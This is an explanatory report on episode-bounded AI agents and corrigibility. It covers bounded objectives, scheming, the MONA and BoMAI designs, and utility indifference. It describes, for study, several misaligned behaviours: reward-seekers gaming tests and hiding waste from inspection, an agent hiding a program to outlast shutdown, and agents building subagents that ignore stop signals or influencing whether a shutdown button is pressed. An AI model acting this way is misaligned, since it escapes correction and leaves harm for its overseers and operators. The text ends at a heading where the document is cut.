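# What episode-bounded agents leave behind: delayed harms, running processes and unfinished commitments

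## What is an episode-bounded agent?

An episode-bounded agent is an artificial agent whose objective covers only what happens during an episode, the period before a set end point. For example, a program might have one hour to tidy a database and be scored on that hour alone. If the tidying causes a crash the next morning, the score stays the same. AI safety researchers have proposed such limits because an agent with nothing to gain after the episode has less reason to pursue long schemes. But the limits also leave harms, dangers and running programs that outlast the episode outside the agent's objective, so somebody else has to deal with them.

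The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. At each time step the agent observes the *state* of its surroundings (the pieces on a board, the files on a disk), picks an *action* and receives a number, the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. The *return* is the sum of the rewards the agent collects, and training searches for a policy with a high expected return. Episodes are easy to mark in chess because each game ends by itself, but for most other work a designer has to decide where an episode starts and stops.

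### The bounded objective

Suppose an episode has $T$ steps and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The objective of an episode-bounded agent with policy $\pi$ is

$$J_T(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over everything that might happen when the agent follows $\pi$. The sum has no term after $T$. An effect that arrives at step $T+1$ can be enormous and still leave $J_T$ unchanged.

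The common alternative has no end point and uses a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1:

$$J_\gamma(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} r_t\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value, and a reward 1,000 steps away for about 0.004%. A discounting agent therefore also gives very little weight to the distant future. But delaying a penalty by one step reduces its discounted value by only 1%, whereas under the bounded objective, delaying a penalty from step $T$ to step $T+1$ removes it entirely.

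*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard way to represent the end of an episode, in which the agent enters a special state that leads only to itself and yields zero reward forever. This works well for a finished game but is a poor description of a server that keeps running after the agent has stopped.

They also ask whether $T$ belongs to the task or only to the training. In one test, a simulated one-legged robot earned reward for hopping forward. When its controller received the remaining time as an input, the robot learned to throw itself forward at the last moment, a "photo finish" that gained some distance but would have ended in a fall had the simulation continued. This is the right behavior for a race that lasts a fixed time, but a mistake if the designers wanted the robot to keep hopping. Pardo and colleagues corrected it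 by adding to the last reward an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. A robot trained this way on episodes of 200 time steps went on to hop for at least a million.

### A bound in the objective and a bound in the training

The phrase "episode-bounded" can describe either the objective written into a system or the training that shaped it. A designer may write $J_T$ into a planning program, which then looks for the policy that maximises it. This program cannot assign value to step $T+1$, because the formula contains no such step. Large language models and most other current systems contain no such formula. Training adjusts their parameters towards behaviour that earned reward within episodes, but the resulting system may have goals that extend beyond the episode.

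Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, emphasized this gap while asking whether advanced AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith calls the relevant period the *incentivized episode*, meaning the period after an action over which training actively punishes a model for failing to optimize. A consequence falls within this period only if it occurs before an update to the model and influences that update. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can last at most six months, because no update responds to anything later, and it may be far shorter.

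None of this limits what the model ends up pursuing. In the section *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. The model could acquire the goal "maximize gold coins over all time", which might score just as well in every ten-minute window, in which case training would not select against it. He cites human evolution as a precedent, since natural selection has operated for a few billion years, yet some people make plans on a scale of trillions.

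He also warns against assuming that the unit developers call an episode (the *intuitive episode*) is the one training enforces. In his example, an agent can each day take 1 point for itself or pass 10 points to the next day's agent, and every day is nominally a separate episode. Krueger and colleagues tested simple learners on this problem in 2020. A basic policy-gradient method, which reinforces actions according to the reward that followed them, learned to take the point. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action has earned, sometimes settled on passing the points almost 90% of the time, although its objective ignored later days. Carlsmith's explanation is that days on which the agent passes points tend to follow one another, so the points received from the previous day raise the running estimate for passing.

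A commenter on Carlsmith's section objected to the definition itself. Suppose an overseer inspects a model's internals and rewards patterns that indicate concern for the far future. The updates respond only to events inside the episode, but they push the model towards a longer-term goal as strongly as the overseer can make them. Carlsmith grants something close to this when he discusses a company that rewards a model, in the short term, for actions that look good for long-term profit. This limited objection seems right. The incentivized episode is useful for identifying which events can shape the updates, but we can't infer from it how far into the future the resulting goals extend.

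*Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, moves the boundary again by defining an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current action. An episode therefore need not match one transcript. If a model does a task and then receives a separate reward for confessing its mistakes, the confession is a distinct episode. Several transcripts that jointly determine one reward would form a single episode. The essay also acknowledges uncertainty about what a reward-seeking model does in deployment, when there may be no reward to seek. One possibility is that it behaves as though it were still in training.

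*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, also from 2026, considers how often training would produce a model that stops at the episode boundary. Among models that pursue reward for its own sake, it compares those that seek it only in the current episode with those that seek it for every copy of themselves. Training text tends to refer to an AI system by a single name, which may lead a model to see all its copies as itself. When episodes affect one another, a model that gives up reward now to benefit another copy scores worse, so training discourages this, but the essay argues that current training mostly lacks this pressure. It gives tentative personal estimates for near-future reward-seeking systems: 55% for the on-episode type, 25% for a beyond-episode type that hides its aims to protect them from training, and 20% for a beyond-episode type that does not. Its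 main empirical evidence is a transcript from a model that researchers deliberately built to exploit its rewards, which the essay treats as weak evidence.

In this report, an episode-bounded agent is one whose objective gives no weight to anything that happens after the episode ends, however it came to have that objective. A system trained on ten-minute episodes may or may not meet this definition.

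### The planned end and the unplanned stop

An agent can also stop before its episode is over, at some step $k$ well before $T$, because someone presses a stop button or the power fails. An early stop differs from the planned end in what the agent could prepare for and in what it loses.

An agent that knows $T$ can plan to finish a task in time or to make a risky move on the last step, as the hopping robot did. An agent without a clock cannot, because the time limit appears to it as a random chance of termination, as Pardo and colleagues explain. Even an agent with a clock cannot plan around an unexpected shutdown in the middle of its work. The *final state*, the condition of the world when the episode ends, may then be one the agent did not aim for, such as a half-moved set of files or a machine with its cover off.

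An agent that is shut down at step $k$ loses the rewards from $k+1$ to $T$. This matters for safety because an agent that expects those rewards to be positive has a reason to avoid the shutdown. The bound at $T$ removes only the agent's reason to survive beyond $T$. Tolerating an earlier shutdown is a separate property, called corrigibility, which has its own requirements.

### Why researchers propose the bound

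An agent that seizes resources or deceives its overseers is usually worse off at first and benefits later. If its objective excludes the later benefit, the scheme only leaves it worse off. Redwood Research applies this reasoning to the extreme case of an AI system taking power from humans. A model that receives its reward after building a single training environment is unlikely to take over in time. If the model treats its entire deployment as one episode, a takeover becomes a much more plausible way to get a high score. The safety a bound provides therefore depends on how long the episode is compared with the time needed for the schemes people worry about.

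The strictest version limits the episode to a single step. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained models by scoring each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action would be later. The overseer had to make this estimate without seeing the action's outcome. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to control any later state or reward, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them up to $T$.

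In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests, such as tests that all had the same right answer, which trivial code could pass. Its measured score rose, but the quality of its code stayed low when the researchers checked it with their own tests. The model trained with the one-step objective got a lower measured score but wrote much better code.

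Farquhar and colleagues describe several limits of the method. It does not stop a single action from earning undeserved reward, such as flattering the user. It removes the incentive that training gives for multi-step exploits, but cannot guarantee that a model will never attempt one for some other reason. The agent also misses good strategies that no overseer would have foreseen. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they judged that those systems could do only limited harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for protecting against advanced AI, lists a limited planning horizon among its mitigations, but similarly warns that a naive version might produce agents incapable of the long-term planning that many users want.

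### The boxed myopic agent

The most fully worked-out case for the bound is a theoretical design called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. The computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while its only door is shut. The button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves. Any remaining steps receive a reward of 0, so an early exit forfeits whatever reward the agent could still have earned.

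BoMAI chooses actions to maximise expected reward over the current episode, according to the model of the world it finds most probable. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can act there only after the episode ends. By then the episode's rewards are fixed, so gaining power in the outside world could not increase them.

The argument depends on both the room and the bound. The bound removes the agent's motive for influencing events after the episode, and the room leaves it no way to influence the outside world during the episode. An agent with the same objective on an internet-connected computer could benefit from acting on the outside world before $T$, for example by gaining control of the system that issues its reward.

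Even inside the room the proof depends on several conditions:

- BoMAI's set of possible world-models must include the true one. This makes the set so vast that no real computer could run the algorithm.
- Nobody may have tampered with the computer. BoMAI might also come to believe that what counts is the number stored in a memory cell, which a duped operator could arrange to have altered after leaving. To discourage such beliefs, the design favours world-models that need little memory while an episode is in progress.
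- That remedy rests on an assumption: accurate models in which reward depends on outside events must use more memory than the true model. Cohen and colleagues offer only an analogy as evidence, namely that among the better-scoring programs on a public leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the environment.
- The result holds in the limit. With a severe enough penalty on memory, BoMAI will very probably become unambitious after some number of episodes and remain so. About the episodes before that, Cohen and colleagues make only informal claims.

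BoMAI is thus a proof that bounded objectives and unambitious behaviour can go together, under conditions that no deployed agent meets.

### The cost of the bound

People who use an agent normally have to live with the results for longer than the agent's objective covers. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analyzes this mismatch mathematically for agents that can run out of resources. Changing the horizon $T$ can sharply change the best policy. An agent with a short horizon may seek out risks that it would be neutral toward, or avoid, if its horizon were long. The person who set the short horizon is then exposed to risks that the agent had no reason to consider.

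Cohen and colleagues found a version of the problem in their own design. BoMAI might try to get a high reward by threatening the operator with damage in the outside world. Once it had the reward, it would have no incentive to disarm the threat, because its objective does not include the outside world. They did not consider this extremely dangerous, chiefly because BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing. An agent that edits live files and starts programs on other machines acts on the outside world directly, and whatever it has started by step $T$ continues without anyone's help.

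## Why would such an agent leave harm behind?

A bounded agent leaves harm behind whenever preventing it would reduce the agent's reward and the harm occurs after the episode ends. The agent can be competent, free of malice and fully aware of what will happen. The results take several forms, and the people who deal with them afterwards have a different task in each case.

A *deferred cost* is one that the agent could have paid during the episode but left to be paid afterward. If an agent skips a disposal fee, for example, the owner of the site will have to pay it the next day.

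A *maturing risk* is a danger that the agent creates during the episode but that can cause harm only after the episode ends. The harm may never happen, but preventing it requires someone to find the danger in time.

A *leftover process* is a program, machine or agent that keeps running after the agent that started it has stopped. It may be harmless, but it can keep producing new effects until somebody finds and stops it, so nobody can compensate for all the harm it might do when the episode ends.

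One piece of work can produce a deferred cost, a maturing risk and a leftover process. Suppose an agent runs a small chemical job and ends up with a barrel of waste. The agent defers the cost of disposal if it leaves the barrel behind. The barrel also corrodes, which is a maturing risk. If the agent leaves on the pump that fills the barrel, the pump is a leftover process.

### The barrel

Suppose completing the task adds 10 to the score and disposing of the barrel subtracts 3 within the episode. If the agent leaves the barrel in place, the barrel leaks five steps after the episode ends and does 100 of damage. With that damage included, the total is 10 − 3 = 7 for disposal and 10 − 100 = −90 for leaving the barrel. The bounded agent leaves the barrel because its own score excludes the later damage, which makes it 7 for disposal and 10 for leaving the barrel.

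The particular numbers hardly matter. Write $R$ for the payment, $c$ for the cost of disposal and $D$ for the damage. Then

$$J_T(\text{leave}) - J_T(\text{dispose}) = R - (R - c) = c$$

and $D$ does not appear. The agent leaves the barrel for any saving above zero, even a hundredth of a point, and for any damage, even a billion. Better foresight would not help, because an agent that predicts the leak perfectly still gets the same two scores. Nor does the probability of the leak matter. If the barrel leaks with probability $p$, the owner should want it gone whenever $100p$ exceeds 3, which means at any risk above 3%. The agent leaves it at every value of $p$.

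The same problem arises in battery scheduling. *Dynamic Energy Management* (2019) describes how to plan power flows over a fixed number of periods at the lowest cost. Unless the planner adds a condition on the final charge, the best plan ends with an empty battery in all but pathological cases, because any energy left in it could have replaced power from a generator. *Optimal Hour-Ahead Bidding in the Real-Time Electricity Market with Battery Storage* (2014) deals with a battery that trades in an electricity market, where leftover energy is still worth money after the planning period. Both works correct the plan by adding a requirement or a value for the final charge, much as AI researchers have proposed penalties on the state an agent leaves behind. The battery is an easy case, though, because its operator knows in advance that the charge is what matters and can measure it with a single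 number.

### What discounting changes

An agent that discounts future reward but has no end point does give the leak some weight. The table compares the two kinds of agent, using a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 per step and assuming the agent has to dispose of the barrel now or never.

| Agent | Steps until the leak | Weight of the damage | Score for disposing | Score for leaving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
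| Episode-bounded | 5 | 0 | 7 | 10 | leaves |
| Discounting | 5 | 95.1 | 7 | −85.1 | disposes |
| Discounting | 348 | 3.03 | 7 | 6.97 | disposes |
| Discounting | 349 | 2.997 | 7 | 7.003 | leaves |
| Discounting | 500 | 0.66 | 7 | 9.34 | leaves |

The break-even delay $n$ solves $100 \times 0.99^n = 3$, which gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.03}{\ln 0.99} \approx 348.9$$

So a discounting agent still has the problem, but only for harms that arrive more than about 349 steps later. That break-even point depends on the size of the damage, and each tenfold increase moves it about 229 steps later. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 moves the break-even point for the original damage to about 3,505 steps. Neither change affects what the bounded agent does.

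The conclusion also depends partly on the assumption that the agent must act now or never. A discounting agent that stays on the site can do better by waiting. If the leak is 500 steps away, it can put off the disposal for 499 steps, which discounts the same loss of 3 to about 0.02 today, and still dispose of the barrel in time. Discounting therefore leads to harm mainly when the agent has only one chance to act. The bounded agent is always in that position, because once the episode is over it has no reason to do anything about the barrel and may no longer be running.

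### Neglect and purpose

The harms described so far come from neglect, since the bounded agent has no wish for the barrel to leak. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, discuss systems that might manipulate people's preferences. They note that removing an incentive for a behaviour differs from prohibiting the behaviour, which may still occur incidentally. A system with no incentive to change people's preferences may still have no incentive to preserve them. Likewise, the bound removes any reason to cause a leak after the episode but doesn't give the agent a reason to prevent one.

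An agent whose goals extend beyond the episode can leave things behind on purpose. For example, Carlsmith's imagined model wants gold coins over all time. If its operators are about to stop it, it might spend effort during the episode on building and hiding a program that would go on collecting coins.

One way to distinguish a bounded agent from one with longer-lived goals is to check whether it gives up reward during the episode to keep something running afterwards. A bounded agent may start a pump because the pump earns reward before $T$, then leave it on because switching it off would slightly reduce its reward. But it will not sacrifice reward to keep the pump going after $T$, whereas an agent with longer-lived goals might. The two also respond differently to incentives. If the operators offer a reward of 4 for disposal, the bounded agent scores 11 for disposing and 10 for leaving, so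 it disposes. An agent that expects 50 units of further work from a hidden program would turn down the same offer.

Neglect is therefore the easier problem to fix, at least for anything that the operators know about and can put a value on. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* makes a related argument that models pursuing reward or a similar measure of success are easier to defend against than models that scheme for long-term power. Separate instances generally share no common goal, and satisfying many of them would take modest or even trivial resources. According to the essay, though, wildly superhuman versions would still pose an enormous risk of humans losing control.

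Still, an outsider who finds a program running on a server the next morning can't tell from the program itself whether it was left there deliberately or through neglect. Neglect doesn't limit the damage either, since a neglected subagent with its own goals may be just as active as one left deliberately. There is a proof that an agent indifferent to whether its subagents can be stopped will give up nothing to keep them stoppable.

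### When the options tie

If disposal doesn't lower the agent's score, leaving the barrel and disposing of it both score 10, and the objective no longer selects between them. Cohen and colleagues' formal design for BoMAI, the boxed agent, breaks ties between equally good policies arbitrarily. In an ordinary planning program, the outcome may depend on which option the code lists first.

When a trained system gets the same reward whether or not it disposes of what it created, reward doesn't make disposal more or less likely. The system then falls back on habits it learned elsewhere. Whether a language model closes its files, for example, may depend on how tidy the code it learned from was. Good habits are worth having, but the bounded objective doesn't maintain them, and if tidying lowers the reward even slightly, further training tends to weaken them.

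Exact ties between acting and doing nothing are probably rare. In one of Pardo and colleagues' small test worlds, the agent lost 1 point for every move on a grid and none for staying in place. Designers add penalties like this to discourage wandering. In such a world, walking to the disposal point always loses points, so an agent that would otherwise be indifferent has a reason to leave the barrel where it is.

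Ties between two ways of doing the job look more common. Suppose the agent can put the barrel in either of two stores, each of which lowers its score by 3, and one of them floods every spring. A person would choose the dry store. The bounded agent gets the same score either way and might choose the one that floods, so it can cause harm after the episode without gaining anything. Any preference for the dry store, however slight, would break the tie without lowering the agent's score.

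### Does the harm show before the end?

Bad work often comes to light quickly, and this restrains the agent. A barrel might leak during the episode, or an inspector might notice it. If a leak before $T$ takes the full 100 off the score, the agent disposes of the barrel whenever the chance of such a leak exceeds 3%. On a long episode, careless work would often lower the agent's own score.

The restraint weakens as the end approaches, and an agent with a clock can exploit this. Pardo and colleagues built a minimal example with two states. The agent starts in the first, where it can stay for no reward or jump to the second for a reward of 1. It can't leave the second state, and every further step there brings a penalty of 1. An agent that knows how much time remains learns to jump on the last step, so it collects the reward and the episode ends before any penalties. An agent without a clock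 can't time the jump, and its best policy in any episode longer than one step is to stay put. Hiding the clock made the agent more cautious here, but it would not help with the barrel, where the agent gains by leaving it at any step if the leak is sure to come late enough.

Delayed signals produce the same gap even without deliberate timing. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) contains a formal model in which signals of harm arrive $D$ steps late. The signal from anything the agent does in the last $D$ steps of an episode therefore arrives after the episode ends. Lengthening the episode makes those steps a smaller share of the work but doesn't reduce their number.

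Harm that occurs within the episode lowers the agent's reward only if the reward function counts it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives the example of an agent that leaves the front door open when it sets off for a shop, and a vase in the house breaks before it arrives. The harm falls within the episode, but if the designers reward only the arrival at the shop, the agent loses no reward. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain that such omissions are easy to make because designers know what the task is and can write a reward for it, but the rest of the reward has to cover everything else the agent ought not to disturb. An episode-bounded agent has this problem too, and it would still have the problem of the barrel even if its designers had listed every possible harm up to $T$.

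Inspection at the end can reward the agent for hiding a barrel instead of disposing of it. If the operators take 100 points off the score for any barrel they can see, the agent compares how many points it would lose by disposing of the barrel with how many it would lose by hiding it. If hiding the barrel loses 1 point, the agent scores 9 by hiding it and 7 by disposing of it.

Developers could instead compute the reward long after the work is done. Redwood Research discusses this possibility, including having a later, far more capable AI system decide the reward, and leaves open whether a reward-seeking model would know or care about it. The model might also try to influence the later judge to serve its own goals.

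### When the next episode starts in the damaged world

Another objection is that the agent will be back. If it works on the same site tomorrow, the leak will spoil tomorrow's score.

The standard theory leaves out this possibility. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* assumes that the environment resets after each episode to a starting state drawn at random from a fixed distribution, so designers can treat every episode as a separate decision problem. The assumption suits its example of a mail-sorting machine, where each episode begins with a new letter. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise assumes that one episode does not affect how the next one works. A leaking barrel left on a site breaks this assumption because it can affect later episodes.

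A bounded agent can leave harm behind even when the harm falls on its own later episodes. Suppose the agent does the same job in a long series of episodes, and each barrel it leaves leaks during the next one. An agent that always disposes of the barrel earns 7 points per episode. An agent that never does so earns 10 in the first episode and −90 in every one after that. In each of those later episodes, the agent can't prevent the previous barrel's leak, so it gets −90 if it leaves the new barrel and −93 if it disposes of it. The bounded agent therefore leaves the barrel again, and after the first episode it earns 97 points less per episode than if it had always disposed of the barrel.

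*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on agents that ignore future reward, describes a button that gives a reward of 1 in the current episode and lowers the reward in the next by 10. An agent that maximises the current reward presses it. One reader objected that it seemed very odd for an action to change the reward of a later episode. The reply was that breaking the independence of episodes was the whole point of the example.

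The essay also finds two cases in which such an agent would hold back. In the first, the agent believes that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and the agent's total is 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its total is probably 0. In the second, the penalty falls on every agent after step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know what step it is on. It should refrain if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000. With the barrel's numbers, the threshold would be 3%.

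The essay counts these exceptions as problems, even though they might seem good for the site's owner, because an agent that gives up reward now to benefit its counterparts at other times could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and misbehave later. The exceptions also depend on an unusual style of reasoning. A commenter on the essay expects common training methods to push reward-seeking models away from it, provided the training includes suitable situations.

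### Training across linked episodes

Training can change whether an agent leaves harm behind, even where the agent's own reasoning would not. The evidence comes from an experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent can take points for itself (defect) or leave its successor better off (cooperate). Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point at the next step, so always defecting averages −½ per step and always cooperating averages 0. Defecting corresponds to leaving the barrel, and cooperating to disposing of it.

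The simple policy-gradient learners almost always defected until Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop of selection called population-based training. Many learners train in parallel, and the method regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of learners from the strongest fifth. With this loop, learners in large populations often cooperated, although each still learned from its current reward alone. The outer loop compared them on results that earlier cooperation had improved.

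Part of this came from selection over a longer period, but cooperation appeared even when selection happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suspect the cause is the same correlation that misled Q-learning, in which an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago too.

*Non-myopia stories* describes how this might look at a larger scale. A hundred stamp-collecting agents each update every 10 days, and every 50 days the trainers replace the 50 worst with copies of the 50 best. The 10-day updates favour agents that collect stamps quickly, while the 50-day selection favours those that collect the most in total. If the agents handled waste instead, a barrel that leaked on day 30 would lower the responsible agent's ranking on day 50.

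So linked training can teach an agent to clean up, but it also rewards other long-range effects. Krueger and colleagues built a toy news recommender whose choice of articles could change what users liked and which users stayed. With the outer loop, the recommender's click predictions improved faster, but its users' interests also shifted further and its audience changed sooner. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. The experiment shows that selection can favour changing the audience even when the designers asked only for better predictions. It cannot show how large the effect would be in a real service, because the researchers built the influence on users into the simulation.

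Krueger and colleagues wanted to suppress such effects, and they counted cooperation in the game as a failure. To prevent it, they rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that no learner stayed to benefit from what it had done. In the game, this brought cooperation down almost to its original level, although it still reached 20% in one setting with only ten learners. Rotation did not work well in the news simulation.

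This remedy is wrong for the barrel because it moves each agent to a new site before its own waste leaks, leaving the next agent to bear the loss. Linking the episodes would give agents an incentive to clean up, but it would also remove the protection against long schemes that separate episodes provide. I see no setting of the training loop alone that achieves both, since both depend on whether later results feed back to the agent that caused them.

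Linking episodes also accounts only for harm that lowers somebody's score. If the barrel leaks after training has finished, or into a neighbour's well, the damage stays outside the objective however many episodes the designers link.

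## Should stopping an agent stop everything it has built?

When an agent's reward gives it no reason to switch off what it has started, people can still try to stop it. But a stop command that halts only the original program may change very little. Suppose an agent has set up twelve smaller programs to run a factory, each on its own machine. If someone stops the agent, the twelve programs carry on with the production schedule, and they may do more harm than before because the agent no longer coordinates them.

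*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proposes that an agent may create new agents only if people can correct and stop those as well. This is one of four requirements in the paper's definition of corrigibility. The other three are that the agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, and tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report the breakage.

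They expect a capable agent to violate these conditions by default, because continuing to operate makes almost any goal easier to achieve. Such an agent could disable its shutdown code, block access to the button or talk the programmers out of pressing it. It could also build new agents without a button.

### Five conditions for a stop button

To make the problem precise, Soares and colleagues consider an agent with a single shutdown button and two goals. The *task utility*, written $U_N$, describes its normal work. The programmers wrote it as a first attempt, so it may contain mistakes. The *shutdown utility*, written $U_S$, rewards shutting down properly. The programmers need to combine them into one utility function $U$ that meets five conditions, which the paper calls desiderata:

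1. $U$ gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. $U$ gives it no reason to prevent the press.
3. $U$ gives it no reason to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. $U$ gives it a reason to build subagents and successor agents only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises the task utility.

An agent could meet the first three conditions and still leave the factory running. It never touches the button and halts at once when someone presses it, but the twelve programs have no way to receive the signal. Desideratum 4 is meant to rule this out, and it applies to choices the agent makes long before anyone presses the button.

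The condition makes subagents stoppable but doesn't itself stop them. When an episode reaches its planned end at step $T$, nobody has sent a stop command, so even perfectly obedient subagents keep running until somebody does.

### The model and the correction term

The model has three steps. The agent takes a first action $a_1$, such as writing software. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. The agent then takes a second action $a_2$, such as halting or carrying on. It chooses $a_2$ to maximise $U$ given what has happened, and it chooses $a_1$ to maximise the average value of $U$, taking into account how it will act later.

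The simplest way to combine the two utility functions is to use the task utility if nobody presses the shutdown button and the shutdown utility if somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that this can give the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. If the shutdown utility is too low, the agent will give up some task utility to make a press less likely. If the shutdown utility is too high, the agent will give up some utility to get the button pressed, for example by causing enough harm to alarm the programmers.

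Setting the two payoffs equal would remove both motives, but it is hard to keep them equal. The programmers may not know how much task utility the agent can expect, and the amount changes as the agent works. For example, an agent that wins a lottery then has more to lose from a shutdown.

*Utility indifference*, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, keeps the balance automatically. It adds a correction term $f(a_1)$ to the shutdown utility:

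$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=\begin{cases}U_N(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{if nobody presses}\\ U_S(a_1,o,a_2)+f(a_1) & \text{if somebody presses}\end{cases}$$

Here $o$ is what the agent observes at the middle step. Write $v_N(a_1)$ for the task utility the agent expects if nobody presses, and $v_S(a_1)$ for the shutdown utility it expects if somebody does. The correction is the difference between them:

$$f(a_1)=v_N(a_1)-v_S(a_1)$$

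If the chance of a press after action $a_1$ is $p$, the expected total is

$$\mathbb{E}[U;a_1]=(1-p)\,v_N(a_1)+p\,\bigl(v_S(a_1)+f(a_1)\bigr)=v_N(a_1)$$

Because the probability $p$ has cancelled out, the agent always takes whichever of two first actions has the higher $v_N$ (Theorem 4 of the paper). It won't give up any task utility to make a press more or less likely. It also still shuts down when told to, because the correction does not depend on $a_2$, so after a press the agent picks its last action by the shutdown utility alone.

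But $v_S$ has also cancelled out, so the agent's choice of first action doesn't depend on how well it will be able to shut down later.

### The heavy machinery

At the start of a construction project, the agent might have to write the software that will control all the heavy machinery. It could design the software so that the machinery halts safely when someone presses the shutdown button. By Theorem 4, the agent won't do this, because it would take a little more time and computing power.

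Theorem 6 is the general form of this result. Suppose one first action has expected task utility higher by $\varepsilon$, and another has expected shutdown utility higher by $\delta$. The agent takes the action with higher expected task utility, however small $\varepsilon$ and however large $\delta$.

To see how the correction produces this, suppose the chance of a press is 0.5. Controllers that ignore the stop signal give a task value of 100 and a shutdown value of −1,000, because the machinery keeps running after the press. Controllers that obey the signal give a task value of 99.9 and a shutdown value of 0.

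| Controllers | Task value $v_N$ | Shutdown value $v_S$ | Correction $f$ | Value to the indifferent agent | Plain weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the signal | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 | −450 |
| Obey the signal | 99.9 | 0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 49.95 |

The indifferent agent compares 100 with 99.9 and builds controllers that ignore the signal. If someone presses the button, the agent loses 1,000 in shutdown utility, but the correction adds 1,100, so it still ends up with 100. A harsher penalty wouldn't help, because with a shutdown value of −1,000,000, the correction would rise to 1,000,100 and the agent would still get 100.

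Unlike the leak from the barrel, this damage may well fall within the period the agent counts, but the correction refunds it.

Once the shutdown button is pressed, only the shutdown utility affects the agent's choice, so it would stop the machinery if it could, but it has already written the software. Soares and colleagues point out that the same problem arises whenever such an agent acquires hardware, starts new processes or rewrites its own code.

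The failure depends on the stop feature lowering the task value. Controllers with a working stop might be easier to test, which could raise the task value, and the agent would then build them for that reason. If the two designs have exactly the same task value, the theorem does not determine which one the agent builds. In most engineering, though, an extra feature takes some extra work, and even a slight loss of task value is enough to cause the failure.

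The indifference construction has another flaw. The agent evaluates its first action as though nobody will press the button, which gives it a reason to arrange for a press whenever things go badly. In the paper's example, a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the only cases without a press are heads, so it expects 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, contrary to Desideratum 3. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix this. The subagent failure seemed harder to fix because the compensation that causes it is central to the method.

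### Putting the shutdown value back

An obvious response is to drop the correction and weight each utility by the chance that it will apply. In the example, controllers that ignore the signal then score 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −450, and controllers that obey it score 0.5 × 99.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 49.95. The agent therefore builds obedient controllers, and would do so whenever the chance of a press is above about 1 in 10,000.

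This brings back the agent's motive to influence whether the button is pressed. With obedient controllers, the agent gets 99.9 if nobody presses the button and nothing if somebody does. Cutting the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1 raises its expected total from 49.95 to 89.91, so the agent would give up to 44.4 of task value to achieve this. If it could push the chance below 1 in 10,000, it would also go back to preferring controllers that ignore the signal, because it has a reason to build obedient ones only while it expects that people might press the button.

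A fixed bonus works only while the project's value stays the same. Suppose the project is worth 99.9 and the programmers add 99.9 to the shutdown utility whatever the agent builds. Obedient controllers then give 99.9 with or without a press, so the agent gains nothing by interfering with the button. The other controllers give 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−900.1) = −400.05, so the agent rejects them. But if the project's value doubles, a press would lose the agent 99.9, so it has a reason to prevent one. If the value falls below 99.9, it has a reason to cause one. The correction term was meant to adjust for such changes, but it also adjusts for changes that the agent makes itself by building machinery nobody can stop.

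According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids the subagent failure but leads agents to act as if they had false beliefs, so they take bad gambles. Holtman and Hudson later proposed repairs that are also meant to make an agent build only subagents that can be stopped.

For an episode-bounded agent, all these sums depend on when the programmers stop adding up the shutdown utility. If they stop at step $T$, a button press on the last step leaves the machinery almost no time to do damage that the sum includes. The −1,000 then shrinks towards 0, and the weighted sum may no longer favour the obedient controllers.

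### What should a stoppable subagent cost?

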